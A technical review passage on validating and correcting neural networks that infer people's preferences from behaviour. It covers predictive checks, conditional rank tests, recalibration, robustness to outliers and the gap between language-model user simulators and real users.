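2. Run the simulated person with this θ in the situations the real person faced.
3. Compute a statistic of the simulated behaviour, such as how often it switches between options.
4. Repeat this many times and see whether the real person's value is typical.

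*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) gives an example with explicit thresholds. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and simulated a complete data set from each, with as many participants and trials as the real one. They then compared the simulated and real group averages of three statistics, each between 0 and 1: how often people chose to work, how often they switched, and their payoff. For each statistic, the model passed if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the real one and failed if fewer than 2.5% were. Otherwise, the result was undecided.

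Whether a check exposes a model's error depends on the statistic used. Suppose a traveller alternates between window and aisle seats on 20 trips. A Boltzmann model infers that they hardly care where they sit. It correctly predicts that they take the window about half the time, but it also predicts about 9 or 10 switches, and the traveller switched 19 times. The number of switches is a better statistic than the share of window seats, because θ can be fitted to match the share, but no value of θ predicts constant alternation.

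Group averages can also hide people whose behaviour the model predicts poorly. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) compared predicted and actual learning curves in a task where one option was more rewarding than the other. The curves were close on average, but about three participants varied their early choices more than the model predicted, and about five chose the less rewarding option unusually often at first. These people may have been trying to reduce their uncertainty before settling on the better option. An observer who treated their early choices as preferences would conclude that they preferred the worse one.

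Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, ran predictive checks on a network that covers more than 14 billion variants of several decision models. They used data from 72 people judging whether statements were true, 149 people naming colours in a Stroop task, and 12 people judging orientations. The predictions reproduced the main patterns in choices and response times. The average error in the response-time quantiles was 110 milliseconds for the truth judgements, 15 for the Stroop task and 34 for the orientation judgements. Some observed values, mainly for slow responses, fell outside the predicted intervals.

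Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the decision models rather than the network, and call the difference between obtaining a posterior and having an adequate model the "theory gap". They may be right, since the network was well calibrated on simulated data. But a predictive check can't distinguish network errors from decision model errors. If the network's posterior is wrong, the predictions will be wrong too, even if the decision model is perfect. For this reason, Schmitt and colleagues consider predictive checks only an indirect measure of misspecification. Repeating the check with a reference posterior for a few participants would show whether the network or the decision model is at fault.

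Another weakness is that a predictive check uses the same data to infer θ and to test the prediction, so the posterior has already moved towards the behaviour used to test it. In the example with one number, the posterior mean for a person with behaviour x is 0.8x, which is most of the way to x. New behaviour simulated from this posterior also has mean 0.8x, with standard deviation 0.67, so the real x falls outside the central 95% of predictions only if it is beyond ±6.6. When s = 2, that happens to about one person in 700, whereas the distance check flags 29%.

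The tester could avoid this double use by inferring θ from some of the person's choices and predicting the others. However, a wrong human model can also predict new choices well, as long as the situations stay the same.

### A rank test near one real person

An ordinary rank test averages over everyone the prior allows, including people quite unlike the one at hand. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, concentrate the test on objectives that are plausible for one real record, x_obs:

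1. Draw θ′ from the network's posterior for x_obs.
2. Run the simulated person with θ′ to get a new record x′.
3. Give the network both records together and take L draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of these draws are smaller than θ′.
5. Repeat this many times and check whether the ranks are uniform.

The posterior for x_obs plays the role that the prior plays in the ordinary test. There are again two equivalent ways of producing a pair of θ′ and x′:

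p(θ′ | x_obs) × p(x′ | θ′) = p(x′ | x_obs) × p(θ′ | x′, x_obs)

The left side describes steps 1 and 2. The right side shows that θ′ is also a draw from the exact posterior given both records. So if the network is exact, the ranks are uniform, as in the ordinary test.

In the example with one number, a person with x = 1.5 has an exact posterior with mean 1.2 and variance 0.2. After a second observation x′, the precision rises from 5 to 9 and the mean becomes (4 × 1.5 + 4x′)/9. If the network always returns half the correct standard deviation, the conditional test measures 72% coverage for the network's 90% intervals, while an ordinary calibration test would measure 59%. The conditional test detects the fault but understates it because θ′ comes from the same overconfident posterior and stays too close to its centre.

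The test is fast with an amortized network, but the training data must include records twice as long as the real one so that the network can read them.

The two kinds of rank test can disagree in either direction. Säilynoja and colleagues tried two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a simple model of grouped data. Both passed an ordinary rank test with 500 simulations, but the conditional test showed that each was badly calibrated for a different data set. In a predator–prey model, the ordinary test showed signs of problems that were absent near the real data. These problems came from combinations of parameters that the prior allowed but the data ruled out.

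Their third case compared two models of human decisions that combine a drift-diffusion process with measurements of brain activity. The amount of evidence a person requires stays fixed during a decision in one model and falls over time in the other. The researchers trained a neural network for each model on simulated records of 50 to 150 trials, then tested both on two real data sets from an experiment on human perceptual decisions.

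Both networks passed the ordinary rank test, at the length of the real records and at twice that length. In the conditional test, the fixed-threshold network had minor problems on one real data set and none on the other. The falling-threshold network was very badly calibrated on both data sets for one parameter, the average time people take to encode what they see.

Säilynoja and colleagues suggest revising the second model, with particular attention to this parameter. A failure always involves an error in computing the posterior. The simulated person generates every x′, so an exact posterior would pass the test even if real people made decisions in a completely different way. The failure is therefore not direct evidence against the model. A wrong model may still be the underlying cause, because real records that no simulated person would produce can make the network's posterior inaccurate.

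Säilynoja and colleagues say that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a posterior. One reason is that a network that returns the prior will pass, as in the ordinary test, unless the tester also ranks the likelihood.

### Widening posteriors that are too narrow

A tester who finds an overconfident network can retrain it or correct its output. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use the results of a calibration test to compute a correction. For each simulated person, they express the error in units of the stated uncertainty:

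error score = (true θ − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation

If the posterior is calibrated, the scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is twice the posterior's standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues stretch every posterior around its mean by a factor of 2.

A test of this correction used a normal model whose posterior had deliberately been made three times too narrow. The scores gave a correction factor of 3.08, and the corrected 95% intervals had 95.1% coverage. A second method, which searches for the factor that gives the right coverage at one chosen level, gave values between 2.98 and 3.17.

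In a more realistic case, the method corrected a variational approximation for a well-known model of test results in eight schools. It widened the approximate posteriors by a factor of about 2.5, although the exact posteriors were only about twice as wide as the approximate ones. The approximate posteriors were also off-centre by varying amounts, and the extra width compensated for this, so the average coverage was right.

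Cai and colleagues show that the correction fails, even if the computation is exact, when it is learned from simulated people made to resemble the real one by drawing their θ from the real person's posterior instead of the prior. For the earlier person with x = 1.5, draws from the posterior average 1.2, and so does the new behaviour x′ simulated from them. The network combines each x′ separately with the original prior, which pulls its estimates back to an average of 0.96. These estimates look too low compared with the draws, so the method "corrects" the original posterior, which was already right, by raising its mean from 1.2 to 1.44 and reducing its standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.41.

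Posterior SBC avoids this mistake by giving the network both records, so that the real person's posterior is the prior in every step. Cai and colleagues expect the simpler method to work approximately in models with many groups or people, where the data determine the population's distribution precisely. Drawing new people from that distribution is then much like drawing them from a correct prior.

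None of these corrections helps when the human model is wrong, because the factor comes from simulated people. If the network is exact for s = 1, the factor is 1, and the intervals for real people with s = 2 still have 69% coverage.

### Sending suspicious cases to slower methods

Li and colleagues combine a fast network with slower methods, and use the distance check to decide who needs them. If a person's summaries are within the normal range, they accept the network's posterior. Otherwise they try to repair it with importance sampling, which gives each draw from the network a weight:

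weight of θ = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / q(θ | x)

The numerator is proportional to the exact posterior, and q is the network's density. Draws that the network gave too little probability get larger weights, so the weighted sample is closer to the exact posterior. This works only if the network's draws cover the region where the exact posterior is concentrated. If they barely reach it, a handful of draws carry nearly all the weight. Li and colleagues detect this by fitting a curve to the largest weights and estimating how slowly its tail falls off. If the estimate is above 0.7, they discard the result and run Markov chain Monte Carlo, starting from the network's draws to save time.

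The table shows what happened to the 15,000 people who took the implicit association test.

| Method | People it received | Results accepted | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, with distance check | 15,000 | 13,498 | 1 minute, after 85 minutes of training |
| Importance sampling | 1,502 | 827 | 47 minutes |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 675 | 554 | 526 minutes |

The whole procedure took 11 hours, compared with an estimated eight days for running Markov chain Monte Carlo on everyone. For 121 people, even the last step did not converge in the time allowed. The distance check also missed some poor posteriors, because the network can handle a record badly even when it looks ordinary. Li and colleagues therefore recommend importance sampling for everyone when accuracy matters most. Both slower methods need a formula for the likelihood, so they cannot be used for every simulated person.

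The workflow corrects approximation error, and Li and colleagues judged its results by their distance from a reference posterior for the same model. If the human model is wrong, a more exact calculation can make the answer worse. In the earlier example, a real person has s = 2 and x = 4, and the correct posterior mean is 1.88. The check flags this person, and the slower methods replace the network's estimate of 2.4 with 3.2, the exact posterior mean for the simulated person. This more than doubles the error.

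For each flagged case, the analyst therefore also has to decide why the summaries are unusual. Slower sampling helps if the prior was too narrow or the network was trained on few people of this kind, but the analyst needs a different human model if the person does not choose the way the simulated person does. The distance alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A predictive check on the reference posterior may help, since the network can't be the cause of a poor fit there.

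### Biases that look like preferences

Some errors pass every check described so far. The traveller in the earlier example values the aisle seat 0.5 more but takes the preselected window seat 62% of the time, exactly like a simulated person with the opposite preference. The network therefore infers a preference with the wrong sign. The summaries look normal because simulated people who choose this way are common. The predictive check reproduces the 62% and any other statistic of the choices. Posterior SBC detects no problem with the computation, and Markov chain Monte Carlo gives the same wrong answer as the network.

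In general, suppose a person with objective θ and some bias behaves exactly as the simulated person would with a different objective θ′:

p_real(x | θ) = p_sim(x | θ′) for every x

A check that uses only x then gives the same results for both people, however much data the tester collects, so the tester cannot use a person's behaviour to detect a bias that looks like a different preference.

Comparing many people helps only if the tester knows how preferences are distributed. If the site preselects the window for everyone, people will choose window seats more often than the prior predicts. That is evidence of a bias if the tester is sure that travellers are evenly divided, but otherwise it may just mean that people like windows. Some errors, such as the reversed sign of β in the earlier example, do not change the population's distribution of behaviour. Schmitt and colleagues would count a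 simulator with this error as well specified, because their definition compares only the distributions of real and simulated data.

The tester can learn more by changing the situation. If the site preselects the window on only half of the trips, this traveller takes it on 62% of those trips and 38% of the others. No simulated person who ignores preselection can produce both rates, so a predictive check that compares the two kinds of trip would fail. The tester would still have to decide which rate reflects what the traveller wants. Most people would say 38%, but that assumes preselection influences the choice without being something the traveller values, for example because it saves effort.

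Straub and colleagues found this ambiguity in real data. They fitted seven cost functions to people's behaviour in three tasks, including one in which people held down a button to slide a simulated puck towards a target. Different cost functions sometimes led to very different conclusions about where a person expected the targets to be. In one condition, the researchers could not tell from the data which cost function was better. A tester needs evidence about the person from outside the task to choose between such explanations.

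## Evidence from people whose preferences were measured separately

A tester who has a separate measure of what people want can calculate coverage on real people instead of simulated ones. This would catch even a wrong inference about a traveller who takes the preselected window seat but prefers the aisle, provided the traveller reported that preference outside the booking site.

Separate measurements of people's preferences are rare. In *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, a typical example, a network used a person's answers to 27 questions about earlier and later rewards to estimate the parameters of a model of how people discount the future. The researchers knew the correct parameters for their simulated participants but not for the real ones.

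### Possible measures of what people want

Experiments on food choice come close to what a tester needs. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes the original version, in which people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between two of them at a time. In some later versions, people bid money for each snack in an auction instead of rating it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, which reanalyses data from both versions, calls the auction incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by bidding exactly what a snack is worth to them.

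Participants sometimes chose the snack they had rated lower. Either the choice or the rating may have been a mistake, so ratings are a noisy measure of preference. In the example with one number, suppose a person's rating equals θ plus an independent error with variance 0.2. The exact posterior's 90% intervals contain the true θ 90% of the time, but they contain the rating only 76% of the time. A tester who treated ratings as the truth would wrongly call the network overconfident. To avoid this, the tester can ask for each rating twice, estimate the error variance as half the variance of the difference between the two ratings, and add it to the posterior variance before computing the intervals.

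Errors that the ratings share with the behaviour are harder to correct. According to *Choice-induced preference change may be the result of fluctuating attention to attributes*, people's ratings change systematically after a choice, and options they first rated similarly end up with ratings further apart. If half of the noise in x carried over into a later rating, a network that returns half the correct standard deviation would appear to have 86% coverage, even though its intervals contain the true θ only 59% of the time. Testers should therefore collect ratings before the behaviour, although people may then try to make choices consistent with their ratings.

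Measured preferences also depend on how the experimenter asks. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, people gave a gamble's probability and its payoff almost equal weight when bidding, but gave more weight to the probability when choosing. A network that inferred risk aversion from someone's choices would look wrong to a tester who checked it against the same person's bids. Collecting more bids and choices would confirm the disagreement but wouldn't show whether the bids or the choices reflect what the person wants.

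Later choices are easy to collect but can repeat the bias in the earlier ones. A model can also predict choices for reasons that have little to do with preference. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), 30 people made 1,800 choices between two images while a camera tracked their eyes. A classifier using all the gaze measurements predicted the chosen image with 75% accuracy, and one using only the last place the person looked reached 76%. The last glance may only reflect a choice the person had already made.

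An experimenter can also assign people a goal, such as the landing pad in Hong and colleagues' game. The tester then knows the goal exactly, but the results may not carry over to people's own preferences, which can be vague or inconsistent.

### Inferring food preferences from eye movements

*Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations* (Russek, Callaway and Griffiths, 2023) compared a network's predictions with preferences that people had reported themselves. The behaviour x was the sequence of a person's eye fixations while choosing between foods, and θ was the value the person placed on each food. A cognitive model simulated the fixations a person would make given a set of values, and the network learned to infer the values from the fixations.

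The researchers first showed that networks could recover the values behind simulated fixations. They had only limited data on real fixations, but pretraining a network on simulated ones helped it predict the preferences that real people reported. This approach was slightly better than inferring preferences from choices alone, and it could also make a prediction before the person had chosen.

The slight improvement reflects both the extra information in eye movements and the pretraining, so it doesn't measure how realistic the simulated people were. Training on human data can also correct some of the simulated people's errors. Russek and colleagues describe predictive accuracy when they summarize their results, but mention no test of calibration.

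Researchers disagree about how gaze and choice are related, which matters for any simulated person that generates fixations. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, an item counts for less while the person is not looking at it. Suppose the left snack is worth 6, the right one is worth 2, and the unattended snack counts for half. While the person looks left, evidence for the left snack builds up at a rate proportional to 6 − 1 = 5. While they look right, the rate is proportional to 3 − 2 = 1. In this model, looking at a snack therefore makes the person more likely to choose it.

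This model implies that people who choose the snack they rated lower spent unusually long looking at it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* found no significant difference of this kind in any of the datasets it tested. The model also implies that the last glance predicts the choice better when both snacks have high ratings, but data from four experiments did not show this. Models in which people direct their gaze optimally, including one that Callaway and others published in 2021, have similar problems.

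The paper proposes that people often decide first and then look at their chosen snack while preparing to press the key. This explains why the last glance predicts the choice, but not the whole relationship between looking time and choice. Gaze probably reflects both the process of deciding and the decision.

A network trained on simulated people whose gaze always influences the decision could therefore become overconfident about real people, because a glance that only follows the decision repeats information already in the choice. In the example with one number, a network that counts x twice, as if it were two independent observations, returns a standard deviation of 0.33 instead of 0.45, and its 90% intervals contain the true value only 77% of the time. It is unknown whether the effect is this large in real gaze data.

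### Choices that depend on the other options

Under the Boltzmann model, adding an option to a list makes every existing option less likely to be chosen, but people sometimes choose an existing option more often after a new one is added. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer one to London, both with free coffee. When a London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice could mistake this increase for a stronger liking for London.

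They used a cognitive model that can explain such effects without assuming that preferences change. The simulated person has a noisy impression of each option's overall value and a noisy sense of which options are better on each attribute. The person combines the two and chooses the option with the highest expected value. The London trip with coffee is clearly better than the one without, which counts as evidence in its favour.

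Exact inference with this model is too slow, so De Peuter and colleagues developed CRCS, which trains one network to estimate the expected values and another to predict the choice. In a test with gambles, the first network ranked three options in the same order as a slower calculation in 92% of cases. Like Straub and colleagues' method, CRCS amortizes the person's decision rather than the inference about the person. An extended version, LC-CRCS, also lets the average features of the available options change each feature's weight.

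The researchers tested the models on human choices between hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. They compared the models with the Boltzmann model, a version of it that considers only the features that vary most between options, and the linear context logit, which learns context effects from data. The first four columns of numbers in the table show the total negative log probability of choices the models had not seen, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the inferred values agreed with district rankings people made separately.

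| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Properties | Agreement with district rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 573 | 3,432 | 7,414 | 103,669 | 0.162 |
| Boltzmann, most varied features | 573 | 3,432 | 7,416 | 103,711 | 0.217 |
| Linear context logit | 553 | 3,305 | 7,290 | 100,683 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 536 | 3,371 | 7,322 | 100,450 | 0.622 |
| LC-CRCS | 536 | 3,276 | 7,345 | 99,147 | 0.525 |

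Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, CRCS put 81% of pairs of districts in the same order as people did, compared with 64% for the linear context logit and 58% for the Boltzmann model.

The linear context logit predicted people's choices between districts better than CRCS did, but its inferred values agreed much less with the separate rankings. A tester who had only the choices would have picked the logit over CRCS. How well a model predicts choices can therefore be a poor guide to how well it infers the preferences behind them.

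This evidence has several limits. Participants judged which districts were most compact, which depends more on perception than on what they want. The analysis pooled everyone's choices, and small groups of participants made the rankings, so it did not test inferences about individuals. The researchers also constrained the models' parameters when comparing them with the rankings but not when predicting choices, and they describe the constraint as essential for good agreement.

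There were also only six rankings. The researchers report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test across them, but a two-sided test on six pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.03. They fitted each model 25 times from different starting points, and the test presumably treated these fits as separate observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The property data contain 530 to 1,060 responses from each participant, so De Peuter and colleagues could test inferences about individuals. For each of 75 people, they chose 25 recorded questions one at a time, updated a posterior after each answer, and computed the expected likelihood of the remaining answers. Both versions of CRCS did better than the other models after every question.

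If this score is the average probability given to the actual answers, overconfidence can raise it. Suppose a person chooses one of two options 70% of the time. A model that correctly assigns that option a probability of 70% scores 0.58 on average, whereas a model that assigns it 100% scores 0.70. The negative log probability in the table does not have this problem. De Peuter and colleagues measured prediction and agreement in these comparisons with people, but not coverage.

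Three further studies of design tasks, including the front structure of a car, used simulated designers whose choices came from CRCS itself. These studies show that the method can recover preferences when its model of the human is correct.

### Assigned targets and unmeasured costs

In *Real-time 3D Target Inference via Biomechanical Simulation* (Moon, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers knew each participant's goal because they had assigned it. One object in a virtual grid turned blue, and the participant had to point at it and click. After the first 80% of a real movement, a network trained only on simulated movements identified the target with 88% accuracy. To match that accuracy, a network trained on human movements needed data from at least seven people, with 250 trials each.

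The network also returned a confidence level, which is the probability density at the most likely target divided by the sum of the densities at all the objects. In one real movement, confidence rose from 7% after 0.25 seconds to 94% after 0.75 seconds. An assistance system used the confidence level to suggest a target only when the inference seemed reliable. When objects were densely packed, people were 71% more accurate and 35% faster with the system than without help. The system's inferences were about as accurate as those of a simpler rule, and Moon and colleagues attribute people's better performance to the confidence estimates.

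Confidence can be useful without being calibrated. If the network gave 99% confidence whenever the correct figure was 90%, designers could get the same behaviour by raising the threshold for showing a suggestion. Calibration would be easy to check here because the target is known. A tester could take one moment from each trial, group the trials by the network's confidence, and count how often the target rated most likely was correct. The 20 participants in the first experiment completed 1,020 trials each, which is enough data for this check. Moon and colleagues mainly report accuracy and speed, not calibration.

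Moon and colleagues' simulated users were between 7% and 16% slower than the human average, depending on the layout. They considered the match good because the simulated average was within one standard deviation of individual participants' averages. This is a lenient standard, since in one layout the difference was about four standard errors of the human average. The network was accurate despite this mismatch, but its confidence could still have been wrong.

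Moon and colleagues' earlier study of typing, menus and pointing did not measure participants' traits separately, but it did check predictions against real users' behaviour. *Supplementary Material for “Amortized Inference with User Simulations”* reports that the simulated typing speed differed from the real average by 1 to 2 words per minute, compared with 7 for a baseline method. But the simulated number of backspaces differed by about 2, compared with 0.8 for the baseline. Networks that returned a single estimate predicted real behaviour about as well as networks that returned a posterior. These results do not show whether the posteriors were calibrated for real users.

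Straub and colleagues also lacked a separate measure of what their participants cared about. In one task, people threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away. The participant shown in the paper threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. The method inferred a prior belief that targets would be around 2.15 metres away, their actual average distance. This match gives some outside support to the inference about beliefs, although the participant may have expected a different distance.

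Straub and colleagues did not run a comparable check on the inferred costs, such as how much the participant minded effort. They compared cost functions by how well each would predict new responses. For one person who had to produce a given force, the best-fitting function combined the size of the error with the effort required. Measuring coverage for real people's costs would have required a separate measure of those costs. An experimenter could provide one by paying participants according to a known rule, but people might still care about things the rule leaves out, such as fatigue.

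### Language models as simulated people

Developers of AI assistants often use language models to simulate users, both to produce conversations and to rate the results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks about flights and online shopping. Each participant played a customer with an assigned goal, talked to the same AI agent as the simulators, and then rated the conversation.

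The researchers measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages six scores: communication style, how users share information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. That simulator scored only 45 for communication style, compared with 87 for people.

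The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all the necessary information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where real people would have objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%.

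More capable language models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The human baseline is also limited, because paid participants playing customers may be less frustrated than people who have really lost a booking. The study's "calibration error" compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, and does not assess intervals for preferences. Since each participant had an assigned goal, a tester could use the conversations to check the calibration of a network that infers what a customer wants.

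In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues studied how the choice of user simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of the same small language model, changing only the simulator each copy talked to. Some simulators were language models told to act like a user, and another was fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. Separate language models judged the conversations and provided the reward, so the simulators affected training only through what they said.

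The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

The role-play assistant earned higher rewards with its own simulator during training, but the improvement did not carry over to people. Testing the assistants with simulators they had not trained with gave advance warning of this. Assistants trained by role-play did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing ones.

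On a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, making the role-playing simulator more realistic improved the assistant trained with it, but less than using a fine-tuned simulator did. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the original assistant in 55% of cases. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 60%, and also giving the simulator a personality, such as impatience, raised it to 61%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won in 68% of cases. Fine-tuning a larger language model as the simulator raised this to 75%, but using a larger model for role-play brought no significant gain.

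The fine-tuned simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing. It made no significant difference to mathematics or programming, where a correct answer depends less on what the user likes. Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred. They did not measure whether a network could infer people's preferences or state its uncertainty correctly.

### How these biases could affect a preference network

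Neither study trained a network to infer preferences from simulated feedback, so the effects described here are inferred and still need testing. The effects also depend on the kind of feedback.

A network trained on overly positive ratings from simulated people would underestimate how satisfied real people are. In the example with one number, let θ be a person's satisfaction and x their rating. Suppose simulated people add 0.5 to every rating but real people do not. The network learns to subtract this 0.5, so its estimates for real people are too low by 0.4 on average, and its 90% intervals contain their true satisfaction only 77% of the time. If each x were an average over 25 times as many ratings, the intervals would almost never contain the true satisfaction.

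Comparing two answers would avoid this error, because a constant added to both ratings cancels out. It would not help if simulated people were more generous to some kinds of answer than to others. For example, if simulated people added points for politeness, a network could mistake a real person's indifference to politeness for a dislike of it.

A network trained on simulated users would be overconfident if their feedback were less noisy than real people's. If the simulated noise had half the standard deviation of the real noise, for example, the network would treat each real answer as more informative than it is, and its 90% intervals would contain the true value only about 60% of the time.

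Simulated users' failure to object to mistakes could have the opposite effect. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are bad, and users never complain about good ones. If simulated users complain about 10% of bad answers, the network learns that an answer without a complaint still has a 47% chance of being bad. If real users complain about 60% of bad answers, the correct figure is 29%. An assistant that relied on this network would keep asking people whether something was wrong when their silence made that unlikely.

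## Methods that tolerate or correct a wrong human model

An analyst who finds that real people differ from the simulated ones can revise the human model, but the new version will still be wrong, though less so. Several methods try to produce a usable posterior despite these errors. They address the gap between simulated and real people, whereas conservative training guards against approximation error. Researchers developed most of these methods for the natural sciences, so it matters whether the errors they were tested on resemble human biases.

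### Expecting corrupted data

One approach treats a real person's summaries, x_obs, as a distorted version of summaries x̃ that a simulated person could have produced. The method of Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, infers x̃ first and then θ:

p(θ | x_obs) = average of p(θ | x̃) over x̃ drawn from p(x̃ | x_obs)

An ordinary network supplies p(θ | x̃). A second network learns how common each x̃ is among simulated people, and a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler combines that estimate with an assumption about the distortion. The assumption gives each summary a 50% chance of being almost exact, with an error of about 0.01 standard deviations. Otherwise the error comes from a Cauchy distribution, which mostly produces small errors but occasionally enormous ones. If the simulator cannot reproduce a summary, the probability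 that the summary is distorted rises above 50%, so the analyst learns which part of the behaviour the human model gets wrong.

In the example with one number, suppose real people respond twice as strongly as the simulated person (s = 2). For someone with x = 4, the method estimates a probability of distortion of about 93%, and its posterior has a mean of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. The 90% interval now contains the correct posterior mean of 1.88, but it is wider than the prior's. For someone with x = 1.5, the probability of distortion stays at 50%, because many simulated people have such an x. The example also violates the method's assumption that the distortion does not depend on θ once x̃ is known, because here the distortion is θ itself.

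Ward and colleagues tested the method on four artificial tasks, none involving human behaviour, with 1,000 pairs of known parameters and distorted data for each. In one task, the data had twice the variance that the simulator assumed. In another, some of an epidemic's weekend cases were reported on the following Monday. The method gave the true parameters more probability than ordinary neural posterior estimation did, and its coverage was more cautious. In one epidemic example, though, it identified the day-to-day correlation of cases as the faulty summary and returned a much narrower posterior than the ordinary network. When the distortion was a little noise in every summary, it could not identify which summaries were wrong.

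The sampler has to run again for every new person. A faster variant adds the distortions to the training simulations, so one network learns to account for them. *MA-SBI* (2026) found that this variant worked well on a model of quick decisions, where the errors were small and roughly additive, but poorly on a benchmark with larger shifts.

In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) applied the same idea to errors that real people make. They studied the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until the person responds. A single very fast guess can make an ordinary network underestimate the time the person needs for seeing and moving and overestimate how much evidence they require. To prevent this, they replaced each simulated response with a random guess 10% of the time. When the guessing times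 came from a heavy-tailed distribution, the network's estimates stayed reasonable until about a quarter of the responses in one condition were extreme outliers.

The robust network performed worse on clean data because it has to allow for guesses even when there are none. Its estimates were 12% to 24% less accurate, depending on the parameter, and its posterior standard deviations were roughly 17% to 32% larger.

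Wu and colleagues also applied both networks to data from three people who judged whether images were bright or dark, with about 4,000 trials under each of two instructions. The robust network produced similar estimates whether or not the researchers had removed outliers first. Its estimates also showed that people required less evidence when told to be fast, as psychologists would expect, whereas the ordinary network's estimates from the raw data did not. The real parameters were unknown, so the test could not measure coverage. Of the errors in these tests, lapses of attention are the closest to human behaviour, but they are occasional mistakes rather than a lasting bias.

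### Limiting the influence of outliers

Other methods leave the training simulations clean and reduce the influence of outliers afterwards. They assume Huber's contamination model, in which most observations follow the human model and a fraction ε comes from some other distribution G:

distribution of real observations = (1 − ε) × p(x | θ) + ε × G

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* keeps a trained network unchanged and corrects only the summaries it receives. A second network learns from simulations to predict what individual observations look like for each summary. For a real data set, the method searches for the summary whose predicted observations are closest to the real ones, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, and gives it to the original network. This measure limits the influence of any single observation, so a very distant outlier distorts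 the result less than a moderate one.

The paper proves that an infinitesimal amount of contamination, ε, changes the posterior only in proportion to ε, wherever the outliers are. In experiments with 100 observations per data set, the method was usually more accurate than ordinary neural posterior estimation, but it could still deteriorate under severe contamination. To make inferences about one person, the method would need many separate observations of that person.

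In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of outliers. Their network learns the likelihood, but they replace the usual log likelihood with a loss that depends on how quickly the log likelihood changes as an observation moves. The loss weights each observation by 1/(1 + d²)², where d is its distance from the centre of the data, so an observation at a distance of 3 counts about a hundredth as much as one at the centre. One version computes a normal posterior from a formula, without sampling.

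They proved that a small amount of contamination can change this posterior only by a bounded amount. In one experiment, they shifted about 10% of 100 observations far from the rest and repeated the inference 20 times. The 95% regions contained the true parameters in all 20 runs, while those from the ordinary likelihood network never did. An exactly calibrated method would also succeed in all 20 runs about a third of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration, but the regions could still be too wide.

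Bharti and colleagues assume continuous data, so their method could suit response times or cursor movements. It doesn't apply directly to a choice between two seats, where the log likelihood has no slope.

The contamination model does not cover a bias that affects every choice, because no clean observations are left for the method to rely on. One could describe the traveller who takes the preselected window seat 62% of the time as having contaminated data, in which 39% of choices are automatic clicks on the window and the rest follow the true preference for the aisle, but 39% is far above the small ε that the proofs cover. Neither choice is an outlier, and simulated travellers who prefer the window behave the same way, so a method that looks for the best match would keep the wrong preference.

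Some errors can be corrected even when they affect every observation. In an epidemic model, *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* found an improvement even when every series had delayed weekend reports. The delay moves 5% of the weekend cases to Monday but leaves most of the epidemic's course unchanged, so the correct parameters still give a close match. The method can therefore help with a constant bias if the bias produces a pattern in the data that no other objective would produce.

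### Learning from unlabelled behaviour

Two methods train on real behaviour whose objectives are unknown, which is often plentiful. The first, domain adaptation, adds a loss term that penalises differences between the summaries of simulated and real behaviour, usually measured by maximum mean discrepancy. This trains the summary network to ignore features that distinguish simulated from real behaviour.

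The example with one number shows when this helps. The simplest adaptation would rescale real people's x to match the spread of simulated people's x. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals before and after rescaling.

| Real people | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| Respond twice as strongly (s = 2) | 69% | 99.6% |
| Respond half as strongly (s = 0.5) | 69% | 69% |
| Respond as assumed, but preferences vary twice as much | 81% | 48% |

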